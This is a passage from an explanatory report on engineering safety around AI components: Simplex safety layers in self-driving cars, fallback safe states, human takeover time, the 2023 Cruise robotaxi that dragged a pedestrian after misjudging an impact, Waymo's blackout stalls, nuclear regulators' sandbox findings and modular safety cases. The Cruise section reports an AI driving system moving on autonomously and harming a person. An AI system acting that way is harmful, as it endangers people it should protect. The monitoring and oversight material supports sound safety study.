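Their starting point is Perception Simplex, an earlier design that applies the Simplex idea to obstacle detection. A machine-learning layer drives the car. A separate safety layer finds obstacles in LiDAR data with a conventional algorithm, and stops the car if the machine-learning layer has missed one. Analysis of the algorithm shows that it will always detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies:

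y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the safety layer is certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high from 30 metres away. A car with the brakes from the pedestrian example can stop within that distance if it is travelling at up to about 62 km/h, so that is its maximum safe speed.

The safety layer does not know where the lanes are, so it may also stop the car for a vehicle parked in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex reduces such stops by passing information in both directions.

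The safety layer can send the machine-learning layer its reason for rejecting an action, such as an obstacle ahead, and request another. It then checks the new action and brakes if that one also fails. Bansal and colleagues prove that this arrangement is always safe if the check never passes an unsafe action and a safe fallback is always available. The proof does not depend on how good the AI is, because the safety layer checks every action it receives.

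In the other direction, the safety layer uses the AI's lane detection to decide whether an obstacle is in the car's path. Here the proof requires more care. Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph in which arrows show how faults can spread, and sort the AI's functions by their position relative to the obstacle detector:

- The safety layer may use an "independent" function, one with no path of arrows to or from the obstacle detector. They place lane detection in this group.
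- It may not use a function that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault there could disable both the detector and its protection.
- They also exclude functions that use the detector's output, because these would create a loop that the proof does not cover.

If only the obstacle detector fails, the safety layer still prevents the collision. This guarantee assumes that all obstacles are stationary or moving away, that every sensor works, and that the safety layer operates within the limits of its analysis. It doesn't cover cases where lane detection also fails.

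The tests used an AI driver called TransFuser++ in a simulator, with ten runs per design in each situation. The researchers made the AI miss an obstacle in every run.

| Design | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, using the AI's lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

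The completed routes took about 15 seconds with either safety layer and 10.5 seconds without one. TransFuser++ cannot accept instructions from the safety layer, so Bansal and colleagues tested such instructions in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. They have not tested communication in both directions together. The gain in completed routes is large, but ten runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 26%, with 95% confidence, so the case for safety depends on the proof.

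The weak point is the proof's definition of "independent", which means only that neither function feeds the other. Both may still depend on something else. TransFuser++, for example, detects lanes and obstacles with one network, using the same camera and LiDAR. The graph condition does not make failures in lane and obstacle detection statistically independent, and an unusual scene could cause both to fail.

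Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex in that case. Suppose a lane error alone makes the car act unsafely 20% of the time, an unprotected obstacle error does so 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer 50% of the time. When both functions fail, their formulas give a 20% chance of unsafe action with Perception Simplex, 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with no safety layer. They describe the extra risk as marginal. But if lane errors always mislead the safety layer, the chance with Synergistic Simplex rises to 92%, the same as with no safety layer.

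Bansal and colleagues reply that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. That is a fair defence of the proof, but the risk still depends on how often both functions fail together. If each fails once in 1,000 scenes and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million scenes. With a β of 5%, they fail together about once in 20,000. Bansal and colleagues did not test this risk, because they assumed correct lane detection in all their experiments.

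## Safe states and the people who take over

Most of the protections described so far end by stopping the machine, for example by halting a robot arm or braking a car. Stopping helps only if it leads to a safe state, which is a condition the system can enter and stay in with acceptably low risk.

A glovebox robot usually has a safe state. If its power fails, brakes hold the arms still until someone decides what to do. An aircraft in flight has no safe state, because it can't stop. When its AI component fails, something else has to keep it flying until it lands, as the Boeing 777's secondary controller would. Engineers call the robot fail-safe and the aircraft fail-operational.

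A nuclear reactor is somewhere in between. Inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction, but immediately afterwards the fuel still produces about 6% of the reactor's full heat, or 180 megawatts in a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power. The shutdown is therefore safe only as long as cooling continues.

### When stopping is dangerous

Whether a machine can stop safely depends on what it is doing and where it is. A robot arm that freezes while gripping a sealed can does no harm, but one that freezes while holding a flask over a heater may start a fire. A car can stop safely in a parking bay but not on a railway crossing.

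A safe state may also be temporary. In July 2026, driverless taxis in San Francisco idled in holiday traffic until their batteries ran out, then blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

Developers of self-driving cars call the safe state they aim for a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) warns in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk in this condition need not be minimal. The term comes from SAE J3016, which defines levels of driving automation, and the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

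A system with a fault can sometimes continue with reduced abilities, which is called degraded operation. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, defined five degraded states for its cars:

| State | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs service | Works normally until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
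| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

A more serious fault leaves the car fewer options for where to stop. The scheme ranks faults that the car detects in itself, so it offers little protection when the car works as designed but misjudges its surroundings.

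### The regulators' chart

Whether people can step in before a wrong output does harm depends largely on how much time they have. The 2024 paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sorts uses of AI on a chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously a failure of the AI could affect safety or security, and the horizontal axis shows how much the AI does without people. The examples for regions one and two below are invented.

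| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three: a tool that helps to design or maintain safety systems | Region four: AI-optimised control and protection of a plant |
| **Failure has little or no effect** | Region one: a tool that suggests an order for office repairs | Region two: a system that runs the heating in an office |

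In region three, people can check an output before anyone acts on it. The regulators ask for a robust check because an unnoticed error could end up in a safety system. If several reactors use the same tool, the error could affect all of them.

In region four, people may be able to check the output, but not in a reasonable time. Suppose an AI component adjusts a cooling valve every second, and an engineer needs ten minutes to check one setting. The component has made 600 adjustments by the time the engineer finishes. A team of 600 engineers could check every setting, but each result would still arrive ten minutes late. The AI therefore has to work properly, or more robust equipment has to contain its failures. Since nobody can yet show how often an AI component will fail, designers mostly have to rely on the equipment. They can instead slow the process down. If the component proposes one setting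 an hour and a person approves it, the system moves to region three.

The chart does not quantify risk, and a system's place on it can be misleading. The regulators' turbine adviser can add to the demands on the reactor's protection system, even though it looks like a region one system because it only makes recommendations about equipment with no direct safety role.

Checking each recommendation separately might not reveal the problem. Suppose the AI recommends dropping 30 maintenance jobs, and each omission adds 0.1 turbine shutdowns a year. An engineer who reviews one recommendation sees one extra shutdown in ten years and may reasonably approve it. Together, the 30 omissions add three shutdowns a year. If each one forces a reactor shutdown, a plant that had one reactor shutdown a year now has four, and its protection and cooling systems have to work four times as often. To catch this,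 the operator needs to set a limit on the total number of demands on these systems and have someone count them.

### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The table combines Exponent's times with Koopman's reconstruction.

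| Time after the impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 seconds | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 5.8 seconds | The car enters a degraded state because of a wheel-speed mismatch, and starts to stop |
| 8.8 seconds | The car stops for the last time |

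The car's response to a collision depended partly on which side had been hit. The software inferred this from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors detected little of the pedestrian except one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software wrongly recorded a side impact. It was designed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

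The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed where it was even after a side impact. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not treat the position as a stopping place. Exponent considers misidentifying the side of the impact the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor.

The car dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It stopped because her body resisted the movement and one rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others, and the software treated this as a fault in the car. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident.

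The car had recent data showing that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. Koopman argues that it should have been required to stay still in that situation until it had at least an override from the remote staff. It moved again after a twentieth of a second. If it had stayed still, the staff would have been connected within about three seconds of the stop. Exponent similarly concludes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

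Such a requirement would have worked despite the wrong side and the map error. It would also cover real side impacts. After a collision, the software treated any object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so failing to recognise the woman did not affect its response. The designers had therefore let the car move by itself after what might be a side impact with a person, and a person hit by the side of the car could also end up in front of a wheel.

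Waiting is also risky, because another vehicle may hit a car that is stopped in its lane. Cruise had introduced the pull-over to get its cars out of traffic. But the car's software can't properly compare the risk of staying with the risk of moving if it hasn't located the pedestrian.

### When a whole fleet stops

A rule that makes a car wait for human confirmation works only if someone is free to respond. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Robotaxis operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

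Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that not all the stops involved dark traffic lights and that some of the cars might not have needed the help.

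A backlog of requests can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. They cope easily with 30 requests a minute. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then waits seven and a half minutes for an answer. A two-thirds increase in requests has lengthened the response time from seconds to minutes, and the waiting cars block the road.

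The power cut was a common cause that could stop cars on every route a fire engine might take to a hospital. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. In its filing, Waymo said it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand.

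Robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. A safety analysis of a single car would not reveal this problem, so the fleet needs its own requirements, such as a limit on how many cars may wait for help at once.

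Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests. Waymo can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This shortens the queue by relying more on the AI. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution during its early deployment. They worked in smaller power cuts, but the company had to adapt them to a larger fleet.

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan because of what police called a "system malfunction". Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some passengers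 were stuck for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries and were still investigating the cause at the time. Many safety designs make a car stop when its driving system fails, as these cars did, but a stationary car on a fast road is a hazard.

### What people can do in the time available

The 2023 sandbox group did not want operators to have to rescue the system in a hurry. ONR and the Environment Agency advise that the system should put itself into a safe state automatically, then give the operator enough time to make an informed decision, such as whether to restart or repair it. They also suggest that a monitor could switch the AI to a "safe or slow mode" when the AI leaves its permitted range.

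A person can prevent harm only if they have time to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. A robot arm 30 cm from the glovebox wall will reach it in 0.6 seconds at 50 cm/s, or in 15 seconds at 2 cm/s. If the arm stops, the operator has as long as the stopped state remains safe.

Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash cites research in which attentive drivers responded to expected hazards in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average, and to unexpected hazards at night in about 2 to 3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 to 42 metres in 2 to 3 seconds. Someone who is only supervising will probably need longer than these drivers, who were already in control, because a supervisor also has to realise that the automation has failed and take over the controls. In the Tempe crash, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

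Supervisors may also watch less closely when the AI rarely fails, as CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn. They give no rates, but some invented figures show how much this could matter:

| | AI fails | Supervisor catches | Harmful failures per million movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| Improved AI | 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 60 |

The AI is ten times more reliable, yet the whole system is slightly less safe. Real supervisors may lose less attention than this, but a company that claims credit for both the better AI and the original supervisor needs evidence that the supervisor still catches as large a share of failures.

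People can also trust the AI too little and overrule its correct outputs. Reactor operators normally know how their instruments work, can memorise the logic circuits, and can check one instrument against another. They can't do this with a neural network because they can't follow its reasoning. The three regulators suggest showing how uncertain the AI is and sounding an alarm when its performance is questionable. The sandbox group wanted users to start from distrust, but recognised that operators may eventually have to justify overruling the AI, which could discourage them from doing so.

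Operators also lose practice. Suppose five technicians carry out 5,000 glovebox operations a year by hand, or 1,000 each. A robot then takes over and needs help with one operation in 500. Each technician now does only two a year, both of which the robot could not handle.

ONR and the Environment Agency list loss of skills as a consequence that a hazard analysis should consider, and the three regulators suggest keeping minimum qualifications for jobs that AI assists. Neither paper measures how fast skills decline. The technicians could practise on a copy of the glovebox without radioactive material. Practising on the real one would keep their skills up but bring back some of the radiation exposure that the robot was meant to prevent.

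### Where no automatic safe state exists

The sandbox's advice assumes that the system has a safe state. If an aircraft's AI component fails in flight, an automatic fallback can take over, but only in situations its designers prepared for. A pilot can deal with combinations of problems that nobody foresaw, such as a failed sensor, a closed runway and a sick passenger at the same time. Even for the glovebox, the sandbox group kept a role for people when the AI enters an undefined fault condition, because designers can't plan a specific response to a fault they haven't defined.

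This argument for human fallback is strongest when people have time to understand the problem, so pilots can be a reasonable fallback in one phase of a flight and a poor one in another. If the AI fails while an aircraft is cruising at 10,000 metres, the pilots may have minutes, provided that something simple holds the aircraft steady. If it fails 30 metres above the runway, with the aircraft descending at 3.5 metres per second, they have less than nine seconds.

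Designers can sometimes give the people who take over more time. When an aircraft is close to the ground, an automatic function could make it climb away from the runway and circle at a safe height. This is safe only until the fuel runs out, but 30 minutes of fuel gives the pilots that long to plan a landing.

Engineers also need to design the handover. The three regulators ask how the person or the AI will recognise that intervention is necessary, how control passes to the person, and when it can go back to the AI. They also recommend training people to identify AI failures, take control and restore the AI afterwards. Engineers can test these steps by triggering failures without warning in a simulator and measuring how long crews take to regain control. The tests should include crews who have just spent hours watching the AI work perfectly, because a crew that expects a failure will probably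 respond faster.

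## What modularity lets engineers and assessors understand

Every limiter, monitor, fallback and human supervisor is another part that engineers and assessors have to follow. The UK regulators' 2023 advice recommends clear requirements for the AI component as an aid to understanding the system, but it does not define understanding. One practical definition is that a person who understands a system can do four things:

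- predict what happens to the whole system when one component fails
- trace a wrong result to the part that caused it
- judge whether a change matters for safety, and what to test again
- check the argument that the system is safe, and find gaps in it

An engineer can often do all four of these knowing only what goes into the neural network, what comes out and what the plant does with the output. None of them requires an explanation of how the network computes its answers. Even a researcher who can show which pixels led the network to report a crack may be unable to do any of them, because the harm from a wrong report depends on how the rest of the plant uses it.

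Bloomfield and Rushby describe the central principle of conventional safety engineering as near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They consider this infeasible for machine learning. They distinguish a trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers gather evidence about the AI component itself, from a dependability perspective, in which engineers arrange the system so that safety relies on simpler parts they understand. Bloomfield and Rushby see a spectrum between the two and concentrate on dependability.

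Engineers with limited knowledge of a system's components can sometimes still show that the system is safe. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a reactor core, whose condition engineers can judge from a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity. This works because a core in trouble changes those readings. When an AI component misses a crack in a weld, no reading changes, so an inspection system needs other checks.

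### A system that inspects welds

One use case in ONR's 2026 sandbox was inspecting radiographs (X-ray images) of welds. A radiographer currently examines the radiographs for defects such as pores and places where the metal did not fuse, because a bad weld could leak radioactive material. In the proposed system, one AI component sorts the radiographs into "cleared" and "with defects", and another sorts the defects into "acceptable" and "actionable". The radiographer then reviews every radiograph with an actionable defect but only a sample of the others.

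In an invented example, 1,000 welds contain 10 actionable defects, and the AI components find 9 of them. The radiographer rechecks 1 in 20 of the radiographs the AI clears and recognises every defect on them. If the AI instead fails completely and clears every weld, the recheck finds half a defect on average, and the other 9.5 go into the plant. The recheck gives almost no protection against any single defect, because it has only a 1 in 20 chance of catching it.

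The recheck is also a slow way to notice that the AI has got worse. It normally finds a missed defect about once in 20,000 welds. If the AI starts missing 5 defects in every 1,000 welds, the recheck finds one about every 4,000 welds, by which time about 19 other defective welds have gone into the plant.

Suppose a weld leaks. If an expert cannot see the defect on the stored radiograph, either the radiography missed it or it developed later. If the expert can see it, the system's records show whether one AI component missed it, the other judged it acceptable, or the radiographer passed the weld.

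This tracing doesn't extend inside the network, so it identifies the component that missed the defect but not the reason. Engineers therefore don't know which other defects the component will miss. If the defect was a crack along the edge of the weld, they can test the component on other cracks in that position, but only if somebody suspects that the position caused the miss. An explanation of the network's internal computation could help them find the cause.

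### A safety case in modules

An assessor can check a safety case more easily if its argument has the same divisions as the system. Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, proposed dividing the argument this way for integrated modular avionics, where many functions share one computer system. A single safety case for one fixed configuration would need rewriting whenever someone changed a function.

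Each module of the safety case contains claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. Its interface lists what people working on other modules need to know: the claims it supports, the evidence it uses, the conditions it assumes and anything it needs other modules to show. The weld system might have these modules, again with invented figures:

| Module | Claim | Evidence | Conditions and support it needs |
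|---|---|---|---|
| Radiography | Radiographs show every actionable defect | Trials on welds with known defects | Steel up to 60 mm thick |
| AI components | They flag at least 90% of actionable defects | Tests on labelled radiographs | Steel up to 40 mm thick; radiographs that show the defects |
| Radiographer | The radiographer recognises every defect on a reviewed radiograph | Qualifications and blind trials | Enough time for each radiograph |
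| Leak protection | No leak harms anyone | Pressure tests and tests of leak detectors | At most 1 weld in 1,000 with an actionable defect |

In Bate and Kelly's method, engineers combine argument modules in three steps. They match the support one module needs to the claims in another, check that the evidence and conditions of both are consistent, and confirm that the target of every cross-reference exists. They then record the match as a contract. This contract resembles the assume-guarantee contracts between components, but it connects arguments instead of signals.

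In the weld example, the consistency check shows that a pipe 50 mm thick meets the conditions for radiography but not those for the AI. Each module is sound, but nobody has shown that the AI works on that pipe. Bate and Kelly warn that this check is easy to state but hard to carry out, because modules often describe the same equipment with different models.

The system-level argument combines the modules. If 10 welds in 1,000 have actionable defects and the AI flags 90% of them, it misses 1, which is what the leak protection module allows. But no module supports the figure of 10. If welding quality drops and 30 in 1,000 have actionable defects, the AI misses 3 even though it still meets its requirement. The safety case therefore needs another module about the welding.

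Bate and Kelly also use a separate module for the interactions between parts, because safety is a property of the whole system. Here, that module would have to cover whether radiographers still examine the sampled radiographs carefully after months in which nearly all were fine.

Readers must also interpret the documents in the same way. Engineers often draw safety arguments as diagrams in the Goal Structuring Notation, which SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) defines. Graydon points out in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument* that readers can interpret the notation's "context" element in several ways and may place too much confidence in an argument as a result. For example, if the context of the AI claim is "steel up to 40 mm", one reader may take this as a limit on use and another as a description of the test samples.

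### Doubts that a tidy diagram can hide

In a diagram of the weld system, the AI components look as well understood as the other parts, although nobody can follow what happens inside them. Reviewers may not look much further. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), they may concentrate on how a safety case is presented because of the work it takes to dig out the argument. People who write safety cases can also mislead themselves. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

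Bloomfield and Rushby developed a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, to counter this. Authors build the argument from only five kinds of step:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The AI finds serious defects" becomes "the AI flags at least 90% of actionable defects in steel up to 40 mm thick".
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as one for each type of defect.
- Substitution replaces one claim with another, for example a claim about radiographs from the plant with a claim about test radiographs.
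- Calculation derives one figure from others. If each of the two AI components handles 95% of actionable defects correctly, and their errors are independent, together they handle about 90%.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to test results or other evidence.

In each step of the argument, the smaller claims should together guarantee the larger one, and authors state any condition this depends on as a "side-claim". For example, if they divide weld defects into pores, wormholes (elongated cavities) and lack of fusion, the side-claim is that no other type matters. A reviewer who knows that welds can also crack can challenge that side-claim.

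Bloomfield and Rushby call such an objection a defeater. Those who write the case must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. They can keep refuted defeaters in the case so that later reviewers with the same doubts can see the answers. The aim is a conclusion that no credible new information would change.

Authors also examine how strongly the evidence favours a claim over its opposite. Suppose an AI component finds all 29 defects in a test. A good component that finds 98% of defects would do this 56% of the time, but a poor one that finds 80% would do it only 0.15% of the time, so the result favours the good component by about 360 to 1. But if the developers chose 29 obvious defects, of which the good component finds 99.9% and the poor one 99%, the same result favours the good one by only 1.3 to 1.

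Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess a finished assurance case from four perspectives: whether its logic is sound, how probable its claims are, how well it withstands objections, and what risks remain. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a 2026 review in which six people spent about four person-months assessing one safety case with Assurance 2.0. They read the case independently, checked its scope and logic, and developed three counter-cases, which argue against the original conclusion.

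Assurance 2.0 can reveal gaps in knowledge but cannot fill them. Bloomfield and Rushby believe that current tests of AI models give very low confidence. They see a need for theories that connect test measurements to how a model will behave in use.

Such knowledge would also make tests more valuable, because under conservative Bayesian inference, a test without failures supports more confidence in a system if there was already good reason for confidence before testing. When that prior confidence is strong, Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that 10,000 hours without a failure can support confidence in about 100,000 more. That might cover the first year, when few units are in service, and experience from that year could then support confidence in the next. They doubt that prior confidence in AI components can be strong enough for this.

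### What ONR's sandbox found

The 2026 sandbox lasted seven months and involved more than 20 people from ten organisations, according to ONR's announcement. It covered nuclear waste as well as weld inspection. In one application, an AI component analyses video of falling sludge drops and advises the operator how far to fill a storage skip. In another, AI helps separate intermediate-level waste from low-level waste.

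For the sorting task, a camera-based AI component identifies particular items, and a conventional gamma detector verifies how radioactive they are. The AI currently detects about 80% of these items. The existing manual process puts no items in the wrong category, and the company wants to match that while sorting faster.

An assessor who knows how these parts connect can ask which items the gamma detector measures. Suppose the AI's job is to pick out intermediate-level items. If the detector measures only the items the AI picks out, the 20 in 100 that the AI misses will stay with the low-level waste. A detector that measures every item can catch them, although the AI's 80% figure is the same in both designs.

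Nuclear companies may buy AI from contractors, but they remain legally responsible for it. ONR therefore expects them to know enough to judge the product and understand how it can fail, and notes that the nuclear sector has few people with these skills. The participants wanted suppliers to provide several things:

- evidence that the component meets its requirements, with transparent performance figures
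- records of where the data, models and software came from
- secure and traceable procedures for updates

ONR warns that intellectual property may limit what engineers and assessors can learn about a component. Clear component requirements help a little, because a buyer can test a component against them without seeing the supplier's code. However, these tests do not show what data the supplier used to train it.

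All the models in the sandbox learned from labelled examples, performed a single task and did not change after training. ONR found that such narrow models can be easier to validate than AI that keeps learning or generates content for many purposes. For instance, a radiographer can check an image for the defect that the AI reports.

Testing can still be difficult when defects are rare. The weld system's target is the current industry standard of detecting 90% of actionable defects with 95% confidence. To show this, the AI would have to find 29 actionable defects in a row, by the formula for failure-free trials. If 1 weld in 100 has such a defect, the company needs about 2,900 welds to collect 29, and about three times as many welds if it wants separate evidence for three equally common defect types. ONR suggests considering synthetic data or data from other applications when real defects are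 scarce.

The developers also train and test the models only on images that contain defects, so their tests cannot measure how often the system flags a sound weld. If it flags 5% of sound welds, the radiographer gets about 50 false alarms per 1,000 welds along with the 9 real defects.

### Which changes need new evidence

ONR advises companies to assess whether a change affects the system's inputs, the quality of its data, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it, since not every change requires complete revalidation. They should also assess unplanned changes, such as a gradual shift in the data.

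A modular safety case can support this assessment. Bate and Kelly sort changes by how far their effects spread:

| Change to the weld system | Modules to revise | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the AI components, which still meet the same requirements | AI components | Local |
| The new version no longer marks where the defect is | AI components, radiographer and interactions | Non-local |
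| The company replaces film with digital images | Potentially all | Architectural |

Adelard expects almost any change to the training inputs to require complete revalidation. This is compatible with ONR's advice if engineers fully retest a retrained component and use the safety case to decide what else to retest. But changing one component can have wider effects. For example, radiographers may have learned to look twice for the defects that the old model tended to miss, while the new model misses a different type. The safety case will not include this kind of coupling unless somebody looks for it.

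Keeping the safety case up to date is difficult. *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) attributes this to the gap between safety analysis and software development, and proposes linking the documents that the two produce.

ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed systems would be incompatible with UK nuclear regulation. It also sees signs that a suitable architecture may make it possible to show adequate safety in some applications. However, the AI did not play a significant role in some of the sandbox's use cases, and other steps partly made up for its failures, so the sandbox provides little evidence about systems that rely heavily on AI. ONR plans to review progress with the companies in early 2027.

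### When every part meets its requirements

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that accidents can happen even when every component meets its requirements, because the danger comes from how components interact. Bate and Kelly accept this. Citing Leveson and the sociologist Charles Perrow, they write that independent component failures pose relatively low risks in safety-critical systems, and warn engineers that a modular argument doesn't mean the system's parts behave independently.

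Suppose the weld inspection team accepts an AI that misses 1 defect in 10, because a pressure test will reveal any leak. The pressure-test team then lowers the pressure to avoid straining the pipes, because the AI now inspects every weld. Both teams meet their written requirements, but a crack that the AI misses can also go undetected in the gentler test.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. A wrong reading from one sensor could make an automatic function called MCAS push the aircraft's nose down, and the developers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of such a fault. Bloomfield and Rushby also write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify an implementation against its requirements. They attribute the accidents to the requirements and the analysis behind them. They don't list the accidents, but if they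 are right, an assessor who only checks each module against its own requirements will miss the most important problems.

Leveson's answer is a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers first list the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, with the actions each one can take and the feedback it receives. For each action, they ask how it could be unsafe, and then look for causes, including interactions between parts that work as designed. In the weld system, the action might be to send a radiograph for human review:

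| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is necessary | The AI clears a radiograph that shows a crack |
| Taking it causes a hazard | The AI sends so many sound welds for review that the radiographer starts to rush |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The AI flags a defect after a robot has welded the next layer over it |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The review ends at the first defect, and the radiographer misses another |

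ONR mentions that robots might machine and weld during the inspection, so the late flag is a realistic concern. A test of the AI's accuracy would not detect the delay, because the AI gives the right answer. STPA still depends on its users' skill, and it does not estimate how likely each scenario is.

The protections also make a system harder to understand. Radiography, two AI components and a radiographer form six pairs of parts that could affect each other. Adding three monitors, for poor images, unfamiliar images and gradual changes in the data, raises the number of pairs to 21. If each monitor can be quiet or in alarm, the radiographer may face eight combinations of monitor states.

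Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this problem. A fire suppression system, for example, reduces one hazard but creates others if it fails. They draw on Perrow's idea that accidents escalate when parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning trouble in one quickly affects the next. New protections should therefore reduce both complex interactions and tight coupling. If the company waits a week before putting a pipe into service, for instance, people have time to investigate an alarm. A monitor that automatically changes the AI's settings may do the opposite.

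### Has anyone measured understanding?

The argument that modularity aids understanding rests mostly on engineering judgement. *Safety Cases* raises the questions of what evidence would show that safety cases meet their users' needs and how researchers could gather it. Some studies have made measurements that partly answer these questions.

*Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* describes a tool that compares an approved version of a system with a new one and highlights the differences. In a user study with a drone control system, the tool helped people identify changes that might affect safety.

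Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi tested how well 61 professionals understood security risk assessments presented in tables and diagrams. Earlier experiments with master's students had found tables easier to understand than diagrams made of icons. This suggests that presentation affects understanding, but the researchers studied security and compared notations, not system designs.

No published study appears to have measured whether assessors understand a modular AI system better than an undivided one. Researchers could test this by planting faults in both designs, giving each design to a separate group of assessors with the same task, and counting the faults each group finds and traces correctly. The main obstacle may be finding enough assessors. If 60% of one group and 80% of the other would find a given fault, researchers need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting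 the difference at the usual 5% significance level. ONR's sandbox involved little more than 20 people in total.

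## Modular design against end-to-end learning

The alternative to dividing an AI system into parts is an end-to-end system, in which one trained network maps sensor data directly to actions or plans. Developers of self-driving cars have taken this idea furthest. NVIDIA, Tesla and the British company Wayve use such networks. Waymo trains large models jointly but argues against relying on a single end-to-end network.

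Companies define "end-to-end" differently. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a pure end-to-end system as one that turns raw pixels into steering commands. NVIDIA uses the term for a unified model that turns sensor data into trajectories. A trajectory is the path the car plans to follow over the next few seconds, so it is still an interface where another component can check the network. At 50 km/h, a three-second trajectory covers about 42 metres, twice the stopping distance of the car in the pedestrian example. A steering command for the next tenth of a second covers only 1.4 metres, so a checker has to predict the rest of the path.

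### The case for a single network

The National Academies show a typical modular design for a self-driving car, with eight vision components, each specialised for a sensor or a task. Other modules combine the outputs of these components and work out where the car is. Further modules plan a path and turn it into steering and braking commands.

One objection to this chain is that its interfaces discard information. If the perception module reports only each object's type, position and speed, the planner receives "pedestrian, standing still" when the camera shows a child watching a ball roll into the road. A single network can use anything in the image that improves its driving.

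Errors also build up from module to module, as in the chain of three models that are each 99% correct. If developers train the whole chain together, its later parts can learn to allow for the usual mistakes of the earlier ones.

Finally, a team can improve its own module without improving the car's driving. Imagine that a perception team has to choose between two detectors:

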